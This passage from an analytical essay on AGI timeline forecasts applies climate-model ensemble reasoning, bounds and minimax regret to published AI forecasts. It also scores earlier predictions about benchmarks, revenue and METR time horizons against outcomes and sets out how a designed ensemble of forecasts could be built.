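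A map with thousands of points also contains far fewer independent pieces of evidence, because neighbouring places have similar errors. In their 2011 presentation, Annan and Hargreaves estimated that the temperature maps had about 4.6 effective dimensions, the rainfall maps 7.5 and the pressure maps 3.4. No test on past or present climate can guarantee that the models are reliable for the future. Annan and Hargreaves accept in *Using the CMIP ensemble for climate prediction* (2015) that the ensemble's lack of an overall design makes probabilistic prediction difficult.

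A rank histogram for AI forecasts would require the same group of forecasters to have answered dozens of fairly unrelated questions whose outcomes are now known. If one unexpectedly good model determines the outcomes of 20 benchmark questions, the 20 ranks provide little more evidence than one. Even a flat histogram for questions with known outcomes would not show whether forecasts of AGI dates behave the same way.

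#### Why an average can do well and still be far off

If the truth need not be near the centre, it may seem strange that the average of many climate models usually beats most of them. Annan and Hargreaves explain this with an identity that holds for any set of numbers:

average squared error of the members = variance of the members + squared error of their average

Suppose three people forecast AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and it arrives in 2060. All three are too early, and their squared errors of 900, 400 and 100 average about 467. The average forecast, 2040, misses by 20 years, so its squared error is 400. The difference of about 67 is the variance of the three forecasts. The spread therefore measures how much averaging reduces the squared error, but not how close the average is to the truth.

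### Possibilities and bounds

The most cautious interpretation treats each forecast as something that could happen, without assigning it a probability. Stainforth and colleagues describe a model run as a "what if" scenario that can still be useful for decisions. This interpretation assumes much less than the others, but readers also learn much less from it, because ten forecasts of an event are no better than one at showing that the event is possible.

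Economists have a more systematic way of working without strong assumptions, called *partial identification*. Researchers start with the data and the assumptions they can defend, then work out every answer consistent with both. The result is usually a pair of bounds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) distinguishes the uncertainty these bounds express from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

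In the survey by Grace and colleagues, for example, respondents gave an average probability of 50% that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2047, but only 15% of the researchers contacted responded. The overall average would be 7.5% (0.15 × 50%) if the other 85% all thought the probability was zero, and 92.5% if they all thought it was certain. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the average for everyone contacted lies between these values. Contacting ten times as many people would not narrow the bounds if still only 15% responded.

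The bounds narrow to 33% and 67% if the average among people who didn't respond is within 20 percentage points of the average among those who did. Readers who think the two groups could differ by more can calculate wider bounds. These bounds describe what researchers believe, and using them to estimate when AGI will arrive would require another assumption about how accurate those beliefs are.

Manski argues that conclusions can win wider agreement when they rest on weaker assumptions. But researchers and the public reward definite answers, which tempts people into what he calls "incredible certitude". One form is "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. A public argument over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050 is an example if each side gives only its date. Most careful forecasters avoid this by publishing a distribution, though that also depends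 on assumptions that readers may not share.

A planner who has bounds but no probabilities can sometimes still choose between options. One rule for doing so is minimax regret. An option's regret is the difference between its result and what the best choice would have given. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

### One pair of AGI dates, read four ways

Most published AGI dates refer to different events, so only a few can be compared fairly. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians, 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, are for the same event, and both assume it happens before 2100. The experts also gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. The last row of the table shows what the experts' distribution implies, using a straight line between the 2039 and 2050 figures.

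| Interpretation | AGI before 2047 | AGI from 2047 to 2050 | AGI after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the members | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Range as a minimum | No probability, but plausible | No probability, but plausible | No probability, but plausible |
| Truth as one more draw | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Possibilities only | Not ruled out | Possible | Not ruled out |
| The experts' own distribution | About 43% | About 7% | 50% |

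Suppose a government can take a measure that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if AGI arrives before 2047. If it estimates the probability by counting the forecasts that fall before 2047, it gets zero and does nothing. If it treats the true date as one more draw from the same distribution as the forecasts, it gets 33%, which is above the 10% needed to justify the measure, so it acts. If it treats the range of forecasts as the minimum uncertainty, it will not dismiss an early date, but it has no probability to compare with the cost.

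Without probabilities, the government can still use minimax regret if it accepts that AGI might arrive before 2047. If it takes the measure and AGI arrives later, its regret is the 10 it spent. If it doesn't take the measure and AGI arrives earlier, it loses 100 instead of spending 10, so its regret is 90. It takes the measure because the largest possible regret is smaller that way. If the measure cost 40, the regrets would be 40 and 60, and the rule would still favour acting, but a 33% probability would no longer be high enough to justify the measure.

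Two of these methods work badly here. Counting gives a 100% chance of AGI between 2047 and 2050, and the one-more-draw calculation gives 33%, but the experts' own distribution gives only about 7%. Both methods fail because the two dates are group medians, which leave out most of the disagreement within a group and each person's own uncertainty, so the actual date of AGI can't be treated as a third median. The eight medians from the Future of Humanity Institute's 2017 exercise, for example, spanned 55 years.

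Someone who has the distributions should therefore use them. If AGI arrives this century and at least one of the two groups has the right distribution, the chance of AGI before 2047 is about 43% or about 50%. Either chance justifies the measure, whether it costs 10 or 40, so the government needn't decide which group to believe. If the government doesn't assume that AGI arrives this century, it has to multiply these figures by the 80% chance that each group gave to AGI before 2100. The chance is then roughly 34% to 40%, and the measure is no longer clearly worthwhile at a cost of 40.

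The spread also depends on whose forecasts are included. In the same survey, the median forecasts for an easier target, an AI that succeeds at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public. Including the public widens the range of medians from two years to nine, even though the evidence about AI is the same.

### When agreement raises confidence

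When the members of an ensemble agree, the spread is small and people tend to become more confident. In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) examines whether they should. She considers three conclusions that agreement might support about a hypothesis, each with its own condition: that it is probably true, that scientists should be much more confident in it, or that their evidence for it is more secure.

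When all the models agree on a hypothesis, it is probably true if at least one of them is probably right about it, and nobody needs to know which one. There is reason to think one of them is right if the models cover the plausible possibilities well, or if the ensemble has a good record of including the truth on similar questions.

For agreement to raise confidence a lot, it must be much more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In Bayesian terms,

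odds after agreement = odds before × P(agreement | true) / P(agreement | false)

If the models would probably have agreed anyway because they share code or assumptions, the ratio is close to one and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

A claim to have evidence is more secure when it can survive the failure of a doubtful assumption. A second model that supports the claim provides this protection only if it doesn't rely on the same assumption as the first.

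Parker found that agreement among the climate models of the time did not meet these conditions for interesting predictions about future climate. Dethier says this seems to be the consensus among people who write about the question, but attributes the problem to agreement as a kind of evidence, not to the models. Researchers may learn more from the same models with other methods, such as fingerprinting.

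Hargreaves and Annan (2014), in *Can we trust climate models?*, are more willing to trust what the models agree on, at least for broad results such as the land warming more than the oceans. They suggest that successful rival models are lacking either because any plausible model would give the same results or because nobody has tried hard enough to build a different one. They favour the first explanation, since climate scientists have strong incentives to produce something new and basic physics independently supports the broad results. But they concede that social pressure and convenience could have made the models too similar, and that the question can't be settled by argument alone.

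### Have AI forecasting methods converged?

Sarma and colleagues claim that independent methods have converged on earlier dates. The dates have moved earlier, but it is much less clear that they are now close together. Biological anchors, the survey of AI researchers and Metaculus once gave dates from about 2050 to 2070, and their later dates run from about 2030 to 2047. The range has shrunk only from 20 years to 17, and even that comparison is rough because the targets differ. Together, the methods support the hypothesis that AGI will arrive sooner than forecasters used to expect, but not that it will arrive around a particular year.

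Parker's condition for probable truth is hard to meet here. The methods don't cover the plausible futures well, since hardly any published forecast includes a long interruption to AI development. Forecasters have usually underestimated near-term progress, which supports the direction of the shift, but they have no track record on AGI itself. Unlike climate models, these methods also each give a probability rather than a single outcome. Even if the survey is exactly right, the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 is only 50%, so agreement on that median, by any number of methods, would not make arrival by 2047 likely.

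Whether agreement between methods justifies higher confidence depends on how much the methods have in common. Suppose each of three methods has a 90% chance of shifting its forecast earlier if AGI is closer than people thought, and a 30% chance if it isn't. A reader starts with even odds that AGI is closer, and then all three forecasts shift earlier.

| How the methods' shifts are related | Ratio of the two probabilities | Confidence that AGI is closer |
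|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 27 | 96% |
| An even chance of separate causes or one shared cause | 5 | 83% |
| One shared cause | 3 | 75% |

If there is an even chance that one cause moved all three methods' results, most of the benefit of having three methods disappears. The actual shifts shared at least one cause, the release of ChatGPT, which came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and which Metaculus users also saw. The agreement should still raise a reader's confidence that AGI is closer, but probably by an amount nearer to the bottom row's figure than the top row's.

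The methods do best on security, at least against some errors. The survey's median moved from 2060 to 2047 before METR had published any time horizons, so a fault in METR's measurements wouldn't undo that result, and neither would a mistake in biological anchors. But if people generally overreacted to the language models of 2022 and 2023, the survey and Metaculus would both be wrong, and analysts who updated biological anchors might have made the same mistake when they chose which recent trends to extend.

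Hargreaves and Annan's question about missing rivals has a different answer for AI, where rival views are easy to find. But few people who hold them have built models that produce dates, so a comparison of forecasting methods mostly leaves those views out. The methods may agree partly because people who expect slower progress have less reason to build such a model.

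## How the forecasts have compared with events

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2040, but many predictions of benchmark scores, company revenue and growth in computing power have come due. Most of the large errors were underestimates of AI, although the record varies by forecaster.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The forecasters came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they expected unusually fast progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas Grace and colleagues' respondents gave 2047.

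| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
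| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The median for Cybench was 20 points too low, apparently because some forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid reporting scores that made their models look dangerous.

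Revenue was the largest miss. The starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

The FrontierMath forecasts were accurate partly because of when they were made. Early in the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and around 10% above it afterward. The same news shifted the whole group's forecasts, which is how forecasters can make the same error without speaking to each other.

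Across the seven questions, an average of 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. There were about 900 intervals, but only seven outcomes to test them against.

Five of the six measures of AI progress ended above the median forecast. If the questions were unrelated and each measure were equally likely to end above or below the median, there would be an 11% chance that at least five would end above it. Two of the five exceeded the median only slightly, so this survey alone is weak evidence that forecasters are biased.

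### METR's time horizon in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Most time horizons use a lower standard of 50%. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

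The experts' median forecast amounts to 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which was the average pace from 2019 to 2025. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo preferred in April, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. The experts may not have calculated it this way, but their median was about what one would expect if the recent speed-up had ended.

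After 8 May, the best system needed to improve by another 10% to pass the experts' median, which would take less than a month at either pace. At those paces, AI would reach eight hours between late October 2026 and late February 2027, well before the panel's medians of 2028 and 2030.

The current time horizon has become harder to determine. In August, Mythos Preview was still the most recent addition to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),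 METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Estimates of the 80% horizon in late 2026 differ widely. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, a figure converted from Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, not measured by METR. Both figures are far above the panel's medians.

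The absolute level of a time horizon is uncertain even after METR has measured it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, a reported horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes could really be anywhere from about 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours, although this wouldn't change who wins a bet on METR's published number.

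### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd's comparison was broader and covered about 18 months of forecasts up to October 2026. He began with informal predictions from his March 2025 article, then used formal forecasts that he and others made on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined that August. He also considered a survey of AI researchers, statements by company leaders, and *AI 2027*.

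| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average in every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
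| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

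Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated interval, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

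The forecasts that proved too low were mostly about what AI can do and how much revenue AI companies earn. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of the year may prove too high.

The FrontierMath forecasts also show how much the choice of forecasters matters. AI Digest's volunteers predicted 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Most of the panel answered later, about a date a year further away, and still predicted less than 32%. Someone who scored only the volunteers would have concluded that forecasters were good at predicting AI progress in mathematics.

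### Choosing which forecasts to score

Todd's choice was reasonable, but it favoured questions on which AI could easily surprise people. A benchmark with a starting score of 2% has far more room above the forecast than one that is nearly solved. In AI Digest's survey, forecasters clearly overestimated progress on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which had the highest starting percentage.

A different choice of forecasts gives almost the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By mid-August, it had settled five of its 12 predictions and counted one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too early, including predictions that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by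 the end of 2025. The site also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while under Todd's rule of thumb it would be nearly right.

Even a single forecast can receive different grades. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, averaged across categories of prediction. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With data up to July 2026, the 65% figure rose to about 75%.

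On other measures, events have moved faster than the scenario. Todd notes that *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as *AI 2027* had projected for five months later.

Progress fell short of some very fast forecasts, at least for a time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen good arguments that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. METR estimated that GPT-5, released that month, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

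Kokotajlo also made errors in both directions in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots by 2026 and that the number was already in the billions. But he had overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories and how much propaganda AI would produce.

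### What went wrong in biological anchors

Biological anchors has been tested against events for longer than most detailed models of AI progress. Its median date, near 2050, is still far off, but people can already check the growth rates that produced it. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, checks them in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's 2025 analysis of Epoch AI data.

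Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but did not allow for longer training runs. Her largest error was in expecting better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall.

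A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. If AGI needs 10^12 times the effective compute of 2020, the time to reach it is

years = 12 / log₁₀(annual growth factor)

This gives about 22 years for 3.6-fold growth, so AGI would arrive in 2042, and 12 years for 10.7-fold growth, so it would arrive in 2032. The more detailed calculation gives similar dates. Davidson's extension of the model originally gave 2043, and Crox got 2030 after correcting the growth rates.

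Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed to match an older system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She reduced this rate because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on such a narrow task. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

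In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader suggested that social pressure might have determined the date in Cotra's forecast. The reader argued that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose, since hardly any other research on the question existed. The reader responded that Cotra had other reasonable choices, because when she moved her forecast to an earlier date in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress.

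It is unclear whether the error in Cotra's forecast came from a mistaken growth rate or from pressure to give a respectable date, but the cause affects what the error implies about other forecasts. A mistaken growth rate misleads only the people who use it, while that pressure could affect forecasters who never looked at Cotra's model.

The corrected date of 2030 is also only partly tested. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Cotra was seriously wrong about the hard part, estimating how much computation AGI requires. Alexander answers that her highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. Nobody can check either claim until AGI exists.

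The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typical. Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research pointed out a few years later that one reason was its use of single values instead of ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. The model's structure did not rule out these early dates, and anyone could have reached them by changing one number.

### Errors in the same direction

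Suppose forecasters answer six questions about AI, and each outcome is equally likely to be above or below their median. If the questions are unrelated, there is only a 1 in 64 chance that all six outcomes will be above the median. An observer who saw this happen could reasonably suspect a bias.

Now suppose that all six outcomes depend on whether AI has a surge of progress, which has a 50% chance. With a surge, each outcome has a 90% chance of being above its median, and without one it has a 10% chance. Each median is still right, because the outcome is above it half the time. But all six outcomes will now be above their medians 27% of the time.

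The second case is closer to what happened. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. Companies had greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. This improved AI's coding and mathematics, and better coding tools brought in revenue. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and company revenue are therefore far from four independent tests.

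The forecasters agreed closely, but their agreement did not indicate how soon a model would reach the time horizon they predicted. All three groups on the panel had medians between 3 and 3.5 hours, and one model reached that range within three weeks of the survey's opening.

Errors from different periods are better evidence of bias because they have fewer causes in common. The superforecasters of 2022 and the forecasters Steinhardt hired both underestimated AI before the current surge. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on benchmarks. By contrast, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the timing of predictions in a 2016 survey, in which 352 AI researchers forecast 32 milestones, to be "just right" overall.

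These results suggest that general panels are slow to accept that a trend has sped up. That is a good reason to adjust their next short-term forecasts upward, but the size of the 2026 errors is a poor guide to how far, because one surge accounts for much of the error.

### Inside the range but far from the centre

If Todd's ranking is right, events fell between what experts expected and what company leaders said. The range of forecasts therefore included roughly what happened, but was not centred on it.

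In a hypothetical set of 100 forecasts of when AI will pass some test, 95 come from panellists, who all give dates after 2027 and average 2030, and five come from company leaders, who all say 2026. If AI passes the test in 2027, the range of dates includes the right year, but the average is 2029.8, and treating the share of forecasts as a probability would have given only a 5% chance of success by 2027. Excluding the leaders because they have shares to sell would have removed the only dates before 2027.

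This is only modest evidence of good coverage. A collection of 100 forecasts would usually contain the outcome anyway. If the truth behaves like one more draw, the 2/(n + 1) rule puts it outside the range only about 2% of the time. Outcomes can also exceed an aggressive scenario, as when Anthropic's revenue passed the figure in *AI 2027*.

### Forecasts that are too slow and dates that are too early

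These results seem to contradict AI Impacts' argument that published dates are biased early. But that argument compares published forecasts with everyone's opinions, while scoring compares them with events. The two are related by

published date − actual date = (published date − average opinion) + (average opinion − actual date)

Suppose the average opinion puts an event 12 years too late, and selective publication makes the published dates 5 years earlier than that. The published dates are then 7 years too late, and removing the selection bias would increase the error to 12 years.

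The two kinds of evidence also come from different forecasts. Todd relied heavily on panels and surveys, which ask people for a number whether or not they would have volunteered one. AI Impacts was concerned with public statements that attract attention, which are the kind AI Forecast Ledger collects. All four of the Ledger's missed predictions gave dates that were too early, as the argument implies, but four is a very small sample, and the site chose them because they attracted attention.

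### Why benchmark results do not settle the AGI question

Epoch AI used AI Digest's survey to test whether people who expect AGI soon had predicted benchmark results better, as they should have if rapid progress on benchmarks favoured early AGI dates. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who gave later dates, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39).

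One explanation is that people who expect similar benchmark scores can disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expected it to take decades. They differed crucially on how closely benchmark scores track progress towards AGI, so a high score that both expected can't settle which of them is right.

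Benchmark tasks are also easier to specify and grade than most work. METR explains that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks mostly involve software, they resemble work for a newcomer who knows nothing about the project, and a computer can grade the results. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to measure.

Tests on messier work have given weaker results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Newsroom America reports that, according to METR's November update, METR's staff judged none of the new evaluations AI models designed for them useful.

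Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. OpenAI's central estimate corresponds to 80% success on tasks of about 12 minutes. A time horizon calculated from benchmarks for the same models is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

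The comparison has an important gap because Anthropic has not published equivalent data. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier in response. Within two weeks of each other in November 2026, Naam and the AI Futures Project used evidence from inside AI companies to argue for opposite changes to the same kind of forecast.

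## What a designed set of forecasts would require

A designed ensemble would start from a list of possible futures and get somebody to model each one. No well-known collection of AI forecasts works like this, but statisticians have long planned experiments this way, and the method carries over in six steps:

1. Fix one target and one set of input data.
2. List the structural choices that a modeller has to make.
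3. Select which combinations of those choices to model.
4. Vary the parameters within each combination.
5. Assign the combinations to teams.
6. Publish every result.

### One target and one set of data

Every team would forecast the same event under the same conditions and give a full probability distribution. This would remove differences that come only from definitions or wording, such as the 69-year gap in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

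Results are easier to compare when every team uses the same data, but any error in the data then affects them all. An error in METR's time horizons, for example, would shift the dates forecast by every team that started from them. Organisers could reduce this risk by varying the data too, perhaps with half the models using time horizons and half using an index of many benchmarks.

### Selecting the structures

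A *full factorial* design includes every combination of the choices. Take the earlier time-horizon example, with a horizon of five hours now and a first doubling of seven months. One choice is whether later doublings also take seven months or each take 10% less time than the one before. The other is whether the target needs a horizon of 160 hours or 5,120 hours, which is about 32 months of full-time work. The four combinations reach the target after these times:

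| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 35 months | 29 months |
| 5,120 hours | 70 months | 46 months |

Only a design that includes both changes together can show how they interact. Starting from the top left, the higher threshold alone adds 35 months and the speed-up alone saves about 6, so adding the two effects would give 64 months. Making both changes gives a result 18 months earlier than that, because the speed-up applies to twice as many doublings.

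The drawback of modelling every combination is the number of models required. Four two-way choices about methods, shape, feedback and interruption give the 16 kinds of future described earlier, and ten such choices would give 1,024. A fractional factorial design models only some of the combinations. If the options in each of the four choices are labelled 0 and 1, one such design uses the eight combinations whose labels add up to an even number. Each option appears in four of the eight, and any two options from different choices appear together in two. If 0 stands for existing methods, a general threshold, strong feedback and no interruption, published models already cover two of the eight and existing models could cover another, so teams would have to build models for the other five.

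Using only eight of the 16 combinations loses some information. If methods and shape have a joint effect on the date, as the threshold and the speed-up do in the table, the eight results can't distinguish it from a joint effect of feedback and interruption. Even all 16 results would not give probabilities, because the combinations need not be equally likely.

### Varying the parameters

Each structure also has uncertain numbers. *Latin hypercube sampling* covers their ranges with few runs. To plan four runs, a modeller divides each parameter's range into four equally likely slices, takes one value from each slice, and shuffles the values so that each appears in exactly one run. Suppose the first doubling takes between 4 and 12 months, the target needs between 3 and 11 doublings, and each doubling takes up to 8% less time than the last. One possible plan, using the middle of each slice, is:

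| Run | First doubling | Doublings needed | Time saved per doubling | Target reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | 8 | 3% | 36 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 4 | 7% | 25 months |
| 3 | 9 months | 10 | 5% | 72 months |
| 4 | 11 months | 6 | 1% | 64 months |

Trying every combination of these values would take 64 runs. Picking four doubling times at random would take no more runs than the plan, but they would land in four different slices only about 9% of the time. With so few runs, a shuffle can still pair long doubling times with high thresholds by chance, so modellers usually make more runs and check the pairings.

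The method samples only the ranges it is given. In 2020, someone might have assumed that algorithms improve by 20% to 70% a year. No sample from that range would have included the 200% that the later analysis of biological anchors found.

### Teams and publication

Different teams get different answers when they analyse the same data to answer the same question. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites a study in which 29 teams analysed one set of football data and disagreed about the size of an effect, and another in which 73 teams disagreed about whether an effect was positive or negative. Among 164 finance teams, results differed between teams by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

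If only one team builds each model structure, nobody can separate the effect of the structure from the habits of the team. Suppose team A models strong feedback and gets 2033, while team B models weak feedback and gets 2041. If both teams build both models, A might get 2033 with strong feedback and 2037 with weak feedback, while B might get 2037 with strong feedback and 2041 with weak feedback. The structure then accounts for four years of the original eight-year gap, and the team accounts for the other four.

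Organisers should assign model structures to teams at random. At present, people mostly model the future they expect, so the number of models of each kind depends on who takes up forecasting. Random assignment would remove this dependence, but a team might do a poor job on a model it thinks is silly, so someone who finds the structure plausible should review the work.

Finally, teams would register each combination before running it, and the organisers would publish every result, including those from models that never reach the target. This would prevent people from withholding unwelcome dates, though journalists could still report only the earliest one.

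### Partial designs that already exist

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the most carefully planned source of AI forecasts, but its plan concerns who is asked to forecast. The panel aims to fill a gap in research on the full range of views about AI, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). When the institute reported its first results, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to represent the United States.

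The panellists all answer the same questions, but the panel doesn't control how they reach their answers, and choosing them by profession added little variety. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The disagreement was within the groups. For example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The institute plans to look for "schools of thought" in the answers, which would be a better basis for choosing panellists than their jobs. The panel also overlaps with the forecasts it might be used to check, since Epoch AI and RAND are among the best-represented policy organisations.

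Climate model comparisons have the opposite gap, because CMIP fixes the experiments but takes whatever models the centres send. The statistician Daniel Williamson has proposed that each centre send several versions of its model, each tuned differently. Gavin Schmidt (2016) reports the proposal in *Tuning in to climate models* and agrees with it. He also describes a survey that found large differences in how centres tune. Nearly all adjusted their models to balance the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, but only about half left 20th-century changes out of the tuning so that they could test their models against them.

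Williamson's proposal would address the problem that every centre submits only its best guess. Schmidt says it would represent more structural uncertainty, but it would mainly add parameter uncertainty, because retuning changes a model's numbers and leaves most of its equations unchanged. AI forecasters could easily adopt the proposal. A group with one model could publish three complete forecasts, one fitted to time horizons, one to company revenue and one to measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

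In *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting*, Higgins, Du and Smith (2018) contrast an "ensemble of convenience" with one that groups build together under an agreed experimental design. They were inspired by ENSEMBLES, a project that ran each of seven seasonal weather models nine times from slightly different starting conditions, four times a year. This design lets researchers compare the differences between models with the differences between runs of one model, although it still covers only seven model structures.

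Forecasts of the same target can still have highly correlated errors if no one selects the models. In the United States, many groups sent weekly predictions of COVID-19 cases to a shared hub. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that the groups' errors were highly correlated. Combining their forecasts gave a 34% improvement, far less than independent errors would have allowed.

Analysts who can't commission new models can choose more carefully among the old ones. Sanderson and colleagues, who showed that the climate archive is not like a random sample, also proposed a method for picking a varied subset of it. They measure the distance δ between each pair of models by how much their simulated climates differ, and give model i a uniqueness weight of

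wᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(δᵢⱼ/D)²))

The sum runs over all the other models j, and D sets how close two models must be to count as similar. A model far from all the others gets a weight of almost 1, and three identical copies get a third each. Another weight is higher for models that agree better with observations. The analyst then removes redundant or inaccurate models one at a time until the subset is small enough.

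Comparing outputs would work less well for AI timelines than for climate models. A climate simulation produces thousands of values, so two models rarely match by coincidence, but a timeline is a single curve. Two forecasters who arrive at 2035 for unrelated reasons would look like copies. It would be better to compare AI forecasts by their inputs and assumptions, although selecting among existing forecasts can't add a type of model that nobody has built.

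### RAND's recommendations

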